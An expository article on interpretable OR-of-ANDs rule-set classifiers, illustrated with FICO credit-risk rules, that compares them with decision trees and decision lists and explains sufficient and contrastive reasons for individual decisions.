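# Rule sets in disjunctive normal form: readable OR-of-ANDs classifiers for high-stakes decisions on tabular data

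## What an OR-of-ANDs rule set is

A rule set in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a model that sorts cases into two classes with a handful of short rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the model predicts "yes" for a case that meets every condition of at least one rule. Logicians call this pattern a disjunction of conjunctions, and machine learning researchers often call it an OR-of-ANDs. A bank could use such a model to predict who will repay a loan, or a hospital to predict who has a disease. The main attraction of a rule set is that the whole model can fit in a few lines of text, so a loan officer or a doctor can read all of it before relying on it.

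### Tables, classes and two kinds of mistake

These models work on tabular data, which has one row for each case, such as an applicant or a patient, and one column for each recorded fact. In binary classification, another column, the label, takes one of two values. A learning algorithm uses rows with known labels to find a model that predicts the labels of new rows. The class that the rules describe is the positive class, and the other is the negative class. A false positive is a negative case that the model puts in the positive class, and a false negative is a positive case that it puts in the negative class.

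The running example in the following pages comes from consumer credit. In April 2018 FICO (2018), the company behind the credit scores that most US lenders use, announced a public competition in explainable machine learning. It gave entrants anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, reproduces the data dictionary. Each record has 23 columns from the applicant's credit report and a label, which is "Bad" if the borrower fell 90 days or more behind at least once in the 24 months after the account opened, and "Good" otherwise.

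If "Good" is the positive class, a false positive is a borrower who falls behind after the model predicted repayment, and the lender loses money. A false negative is an applicant the lender turns away who would have paid on time. These errors harm different people, so a single accuracy figure gives little information about who bears them.

### Conditions, rules and the formal definition

A condition is a yes/no test on one column, such as "age ≤ 45", or the negation of such a test. A rule is a set of conditions joined by AND, and it fires on a case when all of them hold. A rule set joins its rules with OR. Write x_j = 1 when condition j holds for case x, and S_k for the set of conditions in rule k. The prediction ŷ(x) is then

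ŷ(x) = 1 if and only if, for at least one selected rule k, x_j = 1 for every condition j in S_k.

If no rule fires on a case, the prediction is ŷ(x) = 0, the negative class. The order of the rules does not affect the prediction, and a case gets the same prediction whether one rule fires or three.

The definition also allows a rule set with no rules, which gives every case the same answer. Learning algorithms sometimes produce one. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, compared seven methods on 15 datasets, and on a dataset of liver patients two of the methods selected no rules. Those two were right 71.5% of the time, more often than any other method in the comparison, including a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote).

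Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov (2016) point out in *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* that a rule set can express any yes/no function of its conditions. It can do this with one rule for each combination of condition values for which the answer should be yes, joined with OR. With d conditions, this can take up to 2^d rules, which is too many to read when d is large. An OR-of-ANDs rule set is therefore readable only if its rules are few and short. One way to limit their length is to allow at most k conditions in each rule, which gives a k-DNF.

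### A two-rule model of credit risk

Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, give this rule set for the FICO data. Predict that the applicant will repay on time if

1. satisfactory accounts ≥ 23 AND external risk estimate ≥ 70 AND revolving burden ≤ 63%; OR
2. satisfactory accounts ≤ 22 AND external risk estimate ≥ 76 AND revolving burden ≤ 78%.

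Otherwise predict that the applicant will not.

This rule set is the whole model, and it uses only three of the 23 columns. "Satisfactory accounts" counts the past credit agreements on which the applicant paid on time. "Revolving burden" is the balance on revolving debt, such as credit cards, as a percentage of the credit limit. The external risk estimate is a score on which higher means safer, and the data dictionary defines it only as "consolidated version of risk markers". A reader can see exactly how the rule set uses the score, but not how the score was calculated.

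Two invented applicants show how the rules work.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory accounts | 30 | 12 |
| External risk estimate | 72 | 74 |
| Revolving burden | 40% | 20% |
| Rule 1 | fires | fails: too few accounts |
| Rule 2 | fails: too many accounts, estimate too low | fails: estimate too low |
| Prediction | will repay | will not repay |

B has a better risk estimate and less card debt than A, but the model predicts that only A will repay. The first condition of each rule separates applicants with a long record of good accounts from those with a shorter one, and the second group needs a better risk estimate to be predicted to repay. A lender would probably find that sensible.

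The limits on debt run the other way and are harder to defend. An applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and a revolving burden of 70% meets rule 2, so the prediction is "will repay". If the same applicant completes one more account in good standing, rule 2 no longer applies, rule 1 requires a burden of at most 63%, and the prediction changes to "will not repay". A reader can find this flaw in a minute by looking at the rules. FICO had asked entrants to avoid such reversals. Its data dictionary lists risk as falling when satisfactory accounts rise, and a team from Duke University recalls in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that the organisers requested models that respect such one-directional relationships.

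Lawless and colleagues say that this model won the competition. First-hand accounts support a win by an IBM team but don't describe its model. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* puts the school's own team second and a team from IBM Research first. The link between the prize and these two rules therefore depends on the claim by Lawless and colleagues. They were in a position to know, since three of the four worked at IBM Research in 2018. The prize was for explanation, not for predictive accuracy alone. According to FICO, the top score went to the team whose explanations did best on how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not have the model's prediction, and on how long they took to go through.

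### From columns to conditions

A rule set needs yes/no inputs, and most columns in a credit report hold numbers. Binarisation is the step that turns columns into conditions.

For a numerical column the usual method is a ladder of thresholds. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial cuts each column at nine values, chosen so that roughly a tenth of the applicants fall into each of the ten resulting bins. For the external risk estimate the cuts are 59, 63, 66, 69, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 86. Each cut yields a condition ("≤ 59") and its negation ("> 59"). Three of the applicants in the tutorial come out like this on the first four cuts:

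| External risk estimate | ≤ 59 | ≤ 63 | ≤ 66 | ≤ 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 65 | no | no | yes | yes |

All three applicants get a "yes" on the remaining five cuts. The applicants at 64 and 65 now look identical in this column, so no rule built on these conditions can use it to tell them apart. A learning algorithm also can't put a cut at 71, even if that would be the best place for one. Because the estimates are whole numbers, the running example's "≥ 70" and "≥ 76" are equivalent to the conditions "> 69" and "> 75" in this set.

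Thresholds also ignore how far a value is from the cutoff. Rule 1 treats estimates of 70 and 95 the same but separates 69 from 70. The same tutorial roughly indicates how much accuracy this can lose. A simple rule set reached 69.7% accuracy on applicants held back for testing, and a model that used the raw numbers as well as the conditions reached 72.6%. Thresholds can explain only part of that gap, because the second model also adds up 36 weighted terms. It is also much harder to read.

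Converting a categorical column into true-or-false conditions loses no information. Suppose a column "housing" has the values "owns", "rents" and "lives with family". Each value gives two conditions, such as "housing = rents" and its negation, "housing ≠ rents". A rule that covers both owners and renters can then use the single condition "housing ≠ lives with family".

Dash and colleagues also describe splitting a numeric column into intervals and treating each interval as a category, but they used thresholds in their experiments. The choice affects how long the rules get. With thresholds, "estimate above 69" is one condition, while intervals require either several rules, one for each interval above 69, or a string of negations.

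Rule sets also need a way to handle missing values. The tutorial adds a condition for "value missing" and another for its negation. A missing value can be informative. One applicant in the tutorial's sample has no entry for "months since most recent delinquency", and 100% of that person's accounts have never been delinquent. Filling the blank with a zero would wrongly indicate a very recent delinquency.

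### Coverage, precision, overlap and complexity

A rule's coverage is the set of cases on which it fires, whatever their labels. Its precision is the share of those cases whose true label is positive. If rule 1 fired on 300 applicants in a table and 240 of them repaid, its precision on that table would be 80%.

Overlap is the set of cases on which two or more rules fire. The two FICO rules have none, because nobody can have both at least 23 satisfactory accounts and at most 22. Overlap is possible in the rule set that Wei and colleagues learned for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Its first rule has one condition (voice fractal scaling exponent > −6.7), its second has four conditions on other measurements, and a patient can meet both rules. Overlap never changes a prediction in a rule set of this kind, but it affects repairs. If two rules fire on the same false positive,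 deleting only one of them does not correct the error.

Dash and colleagues define complexity as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. The FICO model has two rules with three conditions each, so its complexity is 2 + 6 = 8. The Parkinson's model has two rules and five conditions in total, so its complexity is 7. It is simpler by this measure, though few non-specialists would know what its condition "shimmer:DDA < 0.0361" means, because the count measures how much there is to read and not whether the reader understands the columns. Wei and colleagues count only the conditions, which would give the FICO model a complexity of 6.

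### The mirror form

Some researchers learn models in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND-of-ORs. Negating a model in either form gives a model in the other by De Morgan's laws. Under these laws, "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" means "not A or not B".

Apply this to the FICO model. It predicts that an applicant will not repay when rule 1 fails and rule 2 fails, and a rule fails when any one of its conditions does. So the prediction is "will not repay" exactly when

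(accounts ≤ 22 OR estimate ≤ 69 OR burden > 63%) AND (accounts ≥ 23 OR estimate ≤ 75 OR burden > 78%).

An OR-of-ANDs for one class is always an AND-of-ORs for the other. Multiplying out the brackets and dropping what is redundant turns the refusals back into a rule set of their own. Predict "will not repay" if

1. estimate ≤ 69; OR
2. burden > 78%; OR
3. accounts ≥ 23 AND burden > 63%; OR
4. accounts ≤ 22 AND estimate ≤ 75.

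This version makes the same prediction for every possible applicant, but its complexity is 4 + 6 = 10 instead of 8. It also gives rejected applicants more information. In the original version, no rule fires on applicant B, so B learns only that nothing applied. Here rule 4 fires, and B learns which two facts triggered it.

The designer therefore has to choose which class the rules describe, and this choice can affect accuracy. In the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, rules for the "Bad" class did slightly better than rules for the "Good" class. The learned model predicts "Bad" if the estimate is at most 75 and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the estimate is at most 72 and the applicant has more than 17 such accounts.

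### Rule sets and decision sets

All the rules in a rule set predict the same class. In a decision set, each rule has its own class label, so one model can distinguish between several classes, such as different diseases. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), a case that matches exactly one rule gets that rule's class, and a case that matches none gets a default class. If a case matches several rules, a tie-breaking function decides.

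Ties arise easily. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index passes a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above the threshold meets both. In their experiments, they settled ties with the rule that had the highest F1 score on the training data (F1 combines precision with the share of its class that the rule finds), and they used the most common class as the default. They describe both methods as infrequent, but depending on the dataset, they needed one or the other for 14% to 22% of cases, which a reader could not classify from the rules alone.

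A one-class rule set needs no tie-breaking, because its rules all predict the same class and cannot conflict. Cases that match no rule default to the negative class, and they can make up a large share of the total.

### "Inherently interpretable" and "high-stakes"

Advocates of rule sets call them inherently interpretable, meaning that the text a person reads is the same thing that computes the prediction. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, uses a second method to explain an opaque model's decision. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial contains both. For the data scientist, it prints the rules. For the bank customer, it runs a separate algorithm on a neural network to find which features of the application, if changed, would have altered the outcome. That explanation may be useful, but it is separate from the network, so someone has to check that the two agree.

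Although rule sets are called "inherently" interpretable, they can be too complex to read easily. When Dash and colleagues tuned their algorithm for accuracy, its rule sets had an average complexity of 4.5 on a diabetes dataset and 88 on a census dataset about income. Both kinds fit the definition of a rule set, but a busy person would read only the ones for diabetes.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes of prediction problems that "deeply affect human lives", mainly thinking of healthcare and criminal justice. Lending decisions are also high-stakes, since a wrongly refused loan can leave a family unable to repair their home or run a business. Critics dispute Rudin's argument against opaque models in such settings, and evaluating it requires evidence as well as definitions.

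### Where the idea comes from

The theory dates to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*, which framed mathematically the question of which Boolean formulas a machine can learn from examples. Work on DNF in that tradition mostly assumes data without errors, and Dash and colleagues consider it of limited use for finding short rules in messy records. Practical rule learners developed over the same period. Peter Clark and Tim Niblett's CN2 (1989) and William Cohen's RIPPER (1995) learn one rule, set aside the examples it covers and repeat the process on the rest, a strategy called separate-and-conquer. RIPPER was still among the most accurate rule learners in 2018. From about 2015, as demand for readable models grew, several groups began to treat the choice of rules as a single optimisation problem whose objective includes both accuracy and brevity. Tong Wang and Cynthia Rudin's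 *Learning Optimized Or's of And's* (2015) was an early example, followed by papers from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), Wei and colleagues (2016) and Dash and colleagues (2018). Lawless and colleagues added limits on unequal treatment between groups, in work published in its journal version in June 2023. Rule learners are still often tested on credit decisions. In July 2026, *RASF-LCS*, by Zahvie, Siddique and colleagues, presented a new rule learner for loan approvals.

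## How rule sets differ from decision trees and decision lists

A bank that wants a readable credit model could use a decision tree or a decision list instead of a rule set. Both use the same yes/no conditions as rule sets and are at least as well known. In a decision tree, a case starts at the root, takes one branch after each test and ends at a leaf, which holds the predicted class. In a decision list, the rules are joined by "else if", and the first rule whose conditions the case meets determines the prediction.

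Rule sets, decision trees and decision lists can all make exactly the same predictions if there is no limit on their size. Lakkaraju and colleagues make this point about decision sets, lists and trees, and *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a survey of links between readable rules and opaque models, makes it about lists, trees and decision tables. But a model for human readers has to be short, and a function that takes ten lines in one form can take a thousand in another. The forms also differ in how much of the model a reader has to remember while reading one part of it.

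### Turning trees into rules, and rules into trees

A decision tree can be converted mechanically into a rule set. Each path from the root to a "yes" leaf becomes one rule, which joins the test results along the path with AND, and OR joins the rules. No rule can have more conditions than the tree's depth, which is the number of tests on its longest path, so a tree of depth k gives a k-DNF. The "no" leaves give a rule set for the other class in the same way, also with at most k conditions per rule. Rivest (1987) used this conversion in *Learning Decision Lists* to compare trees with decision lists, which the paper introduced.

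The other direction is harder, because an ordinary tree tests one condition at a time. Take the rule set (a AND b) OR (c AND d), where a, b, c and d are four separate conditions. The natural tree for it looks like this:

- a holds
  - b holds: **yes**
  - b fails
    - c holds
      - d holds: **yes**
      - d fails: **no**
    - c fails: **no**
- a fails
  - c holds
    - d holds: **yes**
    - d fails: **no**
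  - c fails: **no**

This tree has seven leaves and a depth of 4. It repeats the tests of c and d because a case can fail the first rule in two ways, by failing a or by meeting a and failing b. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so each of these two branches needs its own copy of the second rule.

No tree for this function has fewer than seven leaves. The four conditions play the same role, so we can assume the tree tests a first. If a fails, the answer depends on c and d, which takes at least two more tests and three leaves. If a holds, the answer depends on b, c and d, which takes at least three more tests and four leaves. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) gave the function's complete truth table to CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, which needed a tree of depth 4 to fit it. Their own rule learner recovered the two rules.

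Now convert the tree back, one rule for each "yes" leaf:

1. a AND b; OR
2. a AND (not b) AND c AND d; OR
3. (not a) AND c AND d.

The complexity has doubled, from 2 + 4 = 6 to 3 + 9 = 12. The conditions on a and b in the last two rules are unnecessary, since c AND d is enough for a "yes". They appear only because the tree tested a and b first. Anyone who reads a single path of a tree as the reason for a decision can therefore mistake irrelevant conditions for part of that reason.

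### The replication problem

Seven leaves is still a readable tree, but the count grows fast. Suppose a rule set has m rules of two conditions each, with no condition in common. The natural tree starts with the first pair and, at each of the two points where that pair can fail, continues with a whole tree for the other m − 1 pairs. Write L(m) for its number of leaves. Then

L(m) = 2 · L(m − 1) + 1, with L(0) = 1, so L(m) = 2^(m+1) − 1.

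Five rules need 63 leaves, and ten rules need 2,047. Reordering the tests can't reduce these numbers. Whichever condition comes first, one branch must test the remaining m − 1 pairs, and the other must test those same pairs plus a lone condition, which requires at least one more leaf. Each additional pair therefore raises the number of leaves to at least one more than double the previous number.

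A published lower bound covers rule sets of any shape. Rossman (2020), in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*, lists it among the standard inequalities for these models:

leaves in the smallest tree ≥ rules in the shortest rule set for "yes" + rules in the shortest rule set for "no".

The lower bound follows from the conversion above, because every leaf gives one rule for one of the two classes. For the ten pairs, the "yes" class needs ten rules. A rule for "no" must include a failed condition from each pair, or it would also match a case that meets both conditions in some pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to pick one condition from each pair, and each needs its own rule. The tree therefore needs at least 1,034 leaves. The true figure is about twice that, but even a tree with 1,034 leaves is too large to read.

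Giulia Pagallo and David Haussler worked on learning rule sets of this kind in the late 1980s. Pagallo's *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, from that period, named a weakness of decision trees the replication problem. A tree has to repeat the tests for one rule in every place where another rule can fail. In Pagallo's example, one rule has two conditions and the other has three. The smallest tree for them has eight tests, because the three tests for the longer rule appear twice.

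Replication also makes trees harder to learn. The algorithm has to find each copy separately, using only the training rows that reach it. In the tree for ten pairs, the tests for the last pair appear in 512 places. With 10,000 training rows, each place would receive fewer than 20 on average, so the algorithm could easily choose a wrong test or stop too early. A rule learner can evaluate the same pair of conditions on every row in the table.

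### Describing both classes at once

Rule sets look smaller in these counts partly because they describe only one class. The tree's 2,047 leaves also cover the "no" cases, so a reader can confirm a "no" by following a single path. To confirm a "no" from the ten rules, the reader has to find a failed condition in every rule.

Writing out the other class can take many more rules. The FICO model from the previous section grew only from two rules to four when rewritten this way. Cooper and colleagues give a much worse case, with k rules of k conditions each and no condition in common. By the same count as for the ten pairs, the opposite class needs k^k rules, so three rules of three conditions become 27 rules, and four rules of four conditions become 256.

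With a tree, describing the opposite class is free: swap the labels on the leaves. This doesn't make trees small for the functions in that example, since a tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 27 or 256 rules. The advantage is a kind of guarantee. If a tree is small, both classes have short descriptions. A small rule set guarantees a short description of one class only, and the other may run to hundreds of rules. For a bank that has to give reasons to the people it turns down, that is a good argument for checking the size of both sides before settling on a rule set. (How short the reason for a single decision can be is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

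In the same example, a path can be much longer than the reasons behind its answer. Rossman lists an inequality under which some tree for the function is no deeper than the length of the longest "yes" rule times the length of the longest "no" rule, when both rule sets keep their rules as short as possible. For k separate rules of k conditions each, that limit is k². Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such rule sets in general need trees of that depth. So with k = 4, four conditions are always enough to justify either answer, but some cases have to go through 16 tests.

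Trees do save some text, because paths can share one copy of a test, while a rule set must repeat the condition in every rule that uses it. The saving is easiest to see in parity functions, although neither form represents them compactly. A parity function gives "yes" when an odd number of its conditions hold. With two conditions, this means "exactly one of a and b", which might describe patients who take one of two drugs but not both. It needs two rules, (a AND not b) OR (not a AND b), or a tree with four leaves.

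When reversing any one of k conditions changes the correct answer, every rule has to include all k. A rule that left one out would still fire after that condition was reversed, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. Each rule therefore covers just one combination of values. Half of the 2^k combinations are "yes", so the rule set needs 2^(k−1) rules of k conditions, while the tree needs 2^k leaves. For ten conditions, the rule set has 512 rules containing 5,120 conditions, and the tree has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. The tree has about a fifth as many conditions, but both are too large for a person to read.

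Parity is rare in real records, but less extreme functions of a similar kind are common in medicine, such as "at least three of these five symptoms". Cooper and colleagues use majority functions of this type as an example. The rule set needs ten rules for the positive class, one for each choice of three symptoms, and another ten for the negative class. By Rossman's inequality, a tree then needs at least 20 leaves, and the tree that tests one symptom after another until the answer is certain has exactly 20. Its longest path has five tests, while each rule has three conditions. A doctor would write this policy in one line as a count, but neither rule sets nor trees can express a count directly, so both have to list the combinations.

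### Decision lists and their hidden conditions

Pagallo's remedy for replication leads to the third form, the decision list. An algorithm called FRINGE first learns an ordinary tree. For each "yes" leaf, it joins the last two tests on the path with AND and adds the result to the data as a new column. It then learns another tree that can use the new columns, and repeats until no new ones appear. On artificial data from a rule set with ten rules, the final tree had ten tests, each of them one complete rule. A tree like that is a decision list, because a case that passes a test gets "yes" at once and a case that fails moves on to the next test. FRINGE still did badly on a majority of 11 conditions and on a parity of five.

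A list avoids replication because each rule appears only once. The price is that a rule no longer means what it appears to mean. Lakkaraju and colleagues print a decision list for medical diagnosis that begins like this:

1. If respiratory illness AND smoker AND age ≥ 50, then lung cancer;
2. else if at risk of depression, then depression;
3. else if body mass index above a threshold AND age ≥ 60, then diabetes.

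The third rule lists only two conditions, one on body mass index and one on age, but it applies only to patients who match neither of the first two rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues write out its full meaning, which has six conditions: NOT (respiratory illness AND smoker AND age ≥ 50) AND NOT (at risk of depression) AND body mass index above the threshold AND age ≥ 60.

To use the third rule outside the list, a reader also has to expand the first NOT into separate cases. A patient can fail rule 1 by having no respiratory illness, by not smoking or by being under 50. Nobody who is at least 60 can be under 50, so two rules remain. One covers patients with no respiratory illness, no risk of depression, a body mass index above the threshold and an age of at least 60. The other replaces "no respiratory illness" with "non-smoker". The original rule, which had two conditions, becomes two rules with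 four conditions each. Three more rules follow it in the list, then a default, "else diabetes". From the default alone, a reader can learn almost nothing about who gets that prediction.

The "else" does have a purpose, which is to settle the ties that an unordered decision set leaves open. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) treats such ties, under the name "negative overlap", as a basic defect of decision sets, and reports flaws of this sort in models from well-known toolkits. A one-class rule set has none. Written as a list, it is

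if rule 1 then yes; else if rule 2 then yes; …; else no.

Every rule before the final "else no" gives the answer "yes", so their order doesn't matter. Each rule still implicitly assumes that the earlier ones didn't fire, but this has no effect, because if rule 2 fires on a case, the answer is "yes" whether or not rule 1 fired too. Each rule is therefore a complete and true statement about the model by itself, though only for "yes" cases. The final "else no" implicitly includes the negation of every rule above it, just like the default in the medical list.

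### Rivest's theorem and what the order buys

A rule set is thus a special case of a decision list, and Rivest proved that decision lists are strictly more expressive when rules have to be short. If each rule can have at most k conditions, and k is smaller than the number of conditions in the data, decision lists can represent every k-DNF, every AND-of-ORs with at most k conditions in each bracket, and every tree of depth k. For each of these three forms, some such lists have no equivalent within the same limit.

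A rule set becomes a decision list when each rule gets the answer "yes" and a default "no" goes at the end. An AND-of-ORs is the negation of a rule set, so it becomes a list by swapping the answers in that rule set's list. A tree of depth k can be rewritten as a k-DNF, a rule set with at most k conditions per rule, and then as a list. These forms have equal expressive power when rules can be any length, but lists can express more functions when rule length is limited.

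Rivest also claimed that the lists cover more than the k-DNFs and the AND-of-ORs put together. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a mistake in that part of the proof. Rivest had assumed that a function has no rule set with short rules if it has a long rule from which no condition can be dropped, and they gave a counterexample. They then proved a stronger result, so the theorem stands. Their function has n conditions. It gives the answer of condition 1, unless all the other conditions hold, in which case it gives the opposite. A list can express it with at most two conditions per rule:

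1. if condition 1 holds and some other condition fails, then yes (one rule for each of the other conditions);
2. else if condition 1 holds, then no;
3. else if some other condition fails, then no (again one rule for each);
4. else yes.

Some classifications can't be expressed as a rule set with short rules. Suppose there are n conditions, and a case that fails only the first is a "yes" but becomes a "no" if any single condition changes. The rule that covers this case has to name all n conditions, because a rule that left one out would also cover a case that should be a "no". If there is also a "no" case that becomes a "yes" when any single condition changes, then writing rules for "no" instead requires a rule just as long.

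That theorem is about the length of single rules. A rule set for this function needs only n rules, fewer than the list has. But lists can also be far shorter than rule sets. Suppose a bank accepts existing customers who meet any one of ten pairs of favourable conditions, and refuses new customers who meet any one of ten pairs of warning signs. A list needs ten rules that accept existing customers, one that refuses the remaining existing customers, ten that refuse new customers, and a default that accepts the rest, or 22 lines. A rule set for "accept" has to describe the new customers who avoid all ten pairs of warning signs, which takes at least 1,024 rules. A rule set for "refuse" has the same problem with existing customers who miss all ten favourable pairs. The bank could publish the list, but a new customer reading line 15 would have to remember that the first 11 lines had already dealt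 with all existing customers.

Lists can also shorten the long paths of a tree. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* cites a result by Avrim Blum that turns any tree with s leaves into a list of s rules with at most log₂ s conditions each. Such a tree always has a path with at most log₂ s tests. The conversion makes that path the first rule, cuts its leaf off the tree and repeats with what is left. A lopsided tree with 64 leaves can have a path of 63 tests, but the list needs no more than six conditions in any rule. The other tests on the long paths are now implicit in the "else", so a reader of rule 40 has to take into account that the first 39 rules did not match.

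### When a tree does just as well

The examples so far have mostly used rules with no conditions in common. The FICO rule set is different. Both of its rules have a condition on the number of satisfactory accounts, and the two conditions exclude each other, so a tree can start with that column and never repeat a rule. The whole model is a tree of depth 3 with six leaves:

| Satisfactory accounts | External risk estimate | Revolving burden | Prediction |
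|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 23 | ≥ 70 | ≤ 63% | will repay |
| ≥ 23 | ≥ 70 | > 63% | will not repay |
| ≥ 23 | ≤ 69 | not tested | will not repay |
| ≤ 22 | ≥ 76 | ≤ 78% | will repay |
| ≤ 22 | ≥ 76 | > 78% | will not repay |
| ≤ 22 | ≤ 75 | not tested | will not repay |

The tree is arguably the better way to present this model. It has five tests, compared with the rule set's six conditions, and it covers approvals and refusals in one table. Applicant B from the previous section reaches the last row after two tests.

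Yet when Lawless and colleagues ran CART on the FICO data, its trees had an average complexity of 155, against 13.3 for their own rule sets, and were slightly less accurate. To make this comparison, which they call rough, they turned the leaves for the simpler class into rules. Replication can't explain the whole gap, because the six-leaf tree makes the same predictions as the prize model and CART didn't find it. CART builds a tree one test at a time, and Lawless and colleagues tuned only the minimum number of cases per leaf, for accuracy. Much of the difference on this dataset comes from how the two algorithms search, and a better tree learner might remove it.

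Tic-tac-toe is a fairer test of the model forms themselves. The task is to tell from a finished board whether a given player has won, and the exact answer is a rule set with one rule for each of the eight lines of three squares. This rule set has 8 rules and 24 conditions, for a complexity of 32, and the method of Lawless and colleagues found it every time. No square is on all eight lines, so whichever square a tree splits on first, it must check some of the lines in both branches. CART's trees had an average complexity of 67.2 and still misclassified about one board in ten.

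In that comparison, the rule sets were simpler than the trees on 12 of the 16 datasets. CART was simpler on the other four but also less accurate on them. The difference in complexity was clearest on musk, a dataset of chemical compounds, where CART scored 17.0 and the rule set 123.9. Cooper and colleagues counted leaves and rules on 11 datasets and found that their rule sets usually had fewer than half as many rules as CART's trees had leaves. With up to six conditions per rule and trees of depth 6, the averages on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, were 6.4 rules and 51.4 leaves. Some of that gap arises because the leaves cover both classes, while the rules cover only one. On tic-tac-toe, the rule sets were also smaller, with 15.0 rules against 33.8 leaves, but the trees were far more accurate.

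Careful tuning may matter more than the choice between decision trees and decision lists. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares the two in a system where a readable model decides some cases and an opaque model decides the rest. It found no evidence of a difference in accuracy across 13 datasets when both forms were well tuned and decided the same share of cases.

### Depth limits and treatment policies

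A treatment policy specifies who should get a drug, a subsidy or some other intervention. Economists often search for the best policy among decision trees of a small fixed depth, such as 2, to keep the result readable. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, argues that rule sets are a better class to search than these trees.

Chiu's argument starts from the shape of a tree. Every path begins at the root, so every rule that comes out of a tree has to include a condition on the root's column. The same holds lower down, where all paths through a branch share the test at the top of that branch. A rule set has no such restriction. Chiu adds that overlapping rules force a tree to go deeper than either rule is long. The example is a policy that treats a person if

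1. Z = 0 AND Y = 1 AND X = 1; OR
2. Z = 0 AND Y = 1 AND W = 1.

Each rule has three conditions, but the tree needs depth 4. To allow this policy, an analyst must therefore allow all trees of depth 4, which can have up to 16 leaves and, in the worst case, correspond to eight rules of four conditions each. Limiting rule length and total complexity would allow the two-rule policy but exclude the larger ones.

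The claim about depth is correct, but the example is weaker than it looks. The tree can test Z, then Y, then X, and test W only if X fails. With four tests and five leaves, it is about as easy to read as the two rules, because the shared conditions Z = 0 and Y = 1 appear once instead of twice. The problem is using depth to measure readability. A limit of five or six leaves would allow this policy but exclude the 16-leaf trees.

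Chiu's conclusion is more likely to hold for policies whose rules share no conditions, such as three different medical reasons for giving the same drug. Three such rules with three conditions each fit on three lines. The smallest equivalent tree has a path with nine tests and, by Rossman's inequality, at least 3 + 27 = 30 leaves, so any limit on depth or leaves loose enough to allow it would also allow trees that are hard to read.

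## Explaining a single decision

Counts of rules and leaves measure the size of a whole model, but an applicant rejected by a bank usually wants to know which facts about their application led to the decision and what would have changed it. How easy it is to answer these questions from a rule set depends on which decision the model made.

When the prediction is "yes", at least one rule fired, and that rule explains the decision because its conditions all hold and guarantee a "yes" whatever else is true of the case. Explaining a "no" requires a failed condition from every rule, because any rule left out might have fired. If no rule has more than k conditions, k facts are always enough to explain a "yes", but a "no" can require as many facts as there are rules.

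### Two refusals under the FICO rules

Rule 1 of the FICO model requires accounts ≥ 23, estimate ≥ 70 and burden ≤ 63%. Rule 2 requires accounts ≤ 22, estimate ≥ 76 and burden ≤ 78%. Here are two more invented applicants who the model predicts will not repay.

| | Applicant C | Applicant D |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory accounts | 30 | 10 |
| External risk estimate | 68 | 74 |
| Revolving burden | 50% | 50% |
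| Rule 1 fails on | estimate | accounts |
| Rule 2 fails on | accounts, estimate | estimate |
| Facts that settle the decision | estimate | accounts and estimate together |
| Changes that would reverse it | estimate to 70 or more | accounts to 23 or more, or estimate to 76 or more |

C's estimate of 68 is too low for both rules, so C is rejected whatever the other columns contain. A clerk who listed every failed condition would also tell C that 30 accounts is too many for rule 2. This is true but doesn't help C, because having fewer accounts wouldn't get C approved with an estimate of 68.

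D is refused because the account count rules out rule 1 and the risk estimate rules out rule 2. Neither fact rules out both rules, so changing either one would reverse the refusal. These are hypothetical changes to the model's inputs. In real life, 13 more accounts in good standing would probably change D's risk estimate too.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Two definitions make this precise. Let v be the case, with value v_i for feature i, and let κ be the model, so that κ(v) is the decision. A set A of features is sufficient if

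for every possible case x: if x_i = v_i for all i in A, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature. The term comes from Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and other researchers call it an abductive explanation. C's sufficient reason is {estimate}, and D's is {accounts, estimate}.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features whose values could be changed so as to reverse the decision:

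for some possible case x: x_i = v_i for all i outside C, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

D has two of these, {accounts} and {estimate}.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, changing the features in the contrastive explanation would reverse the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient reason, so the reason would not be sufficient.

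Some decisions have several sufficient reasons. Applicant E is like D but with a revolving burden of 70%, so rule 1 fails on both accounts and burden. E's refusal has two sufficient reasons, {accounts, estimate} and {estimate, burden}. It also has two contrastive explanations: raising the estimate to 76, or reaching 23 accounts and lowering the burden to 63%. A lender could truthfully tell E that the problem was a low estimate and a short record, or that it was a low estimate and heavy card debt. If the lender gives only one of these reasons, E can't see that it chose between them.

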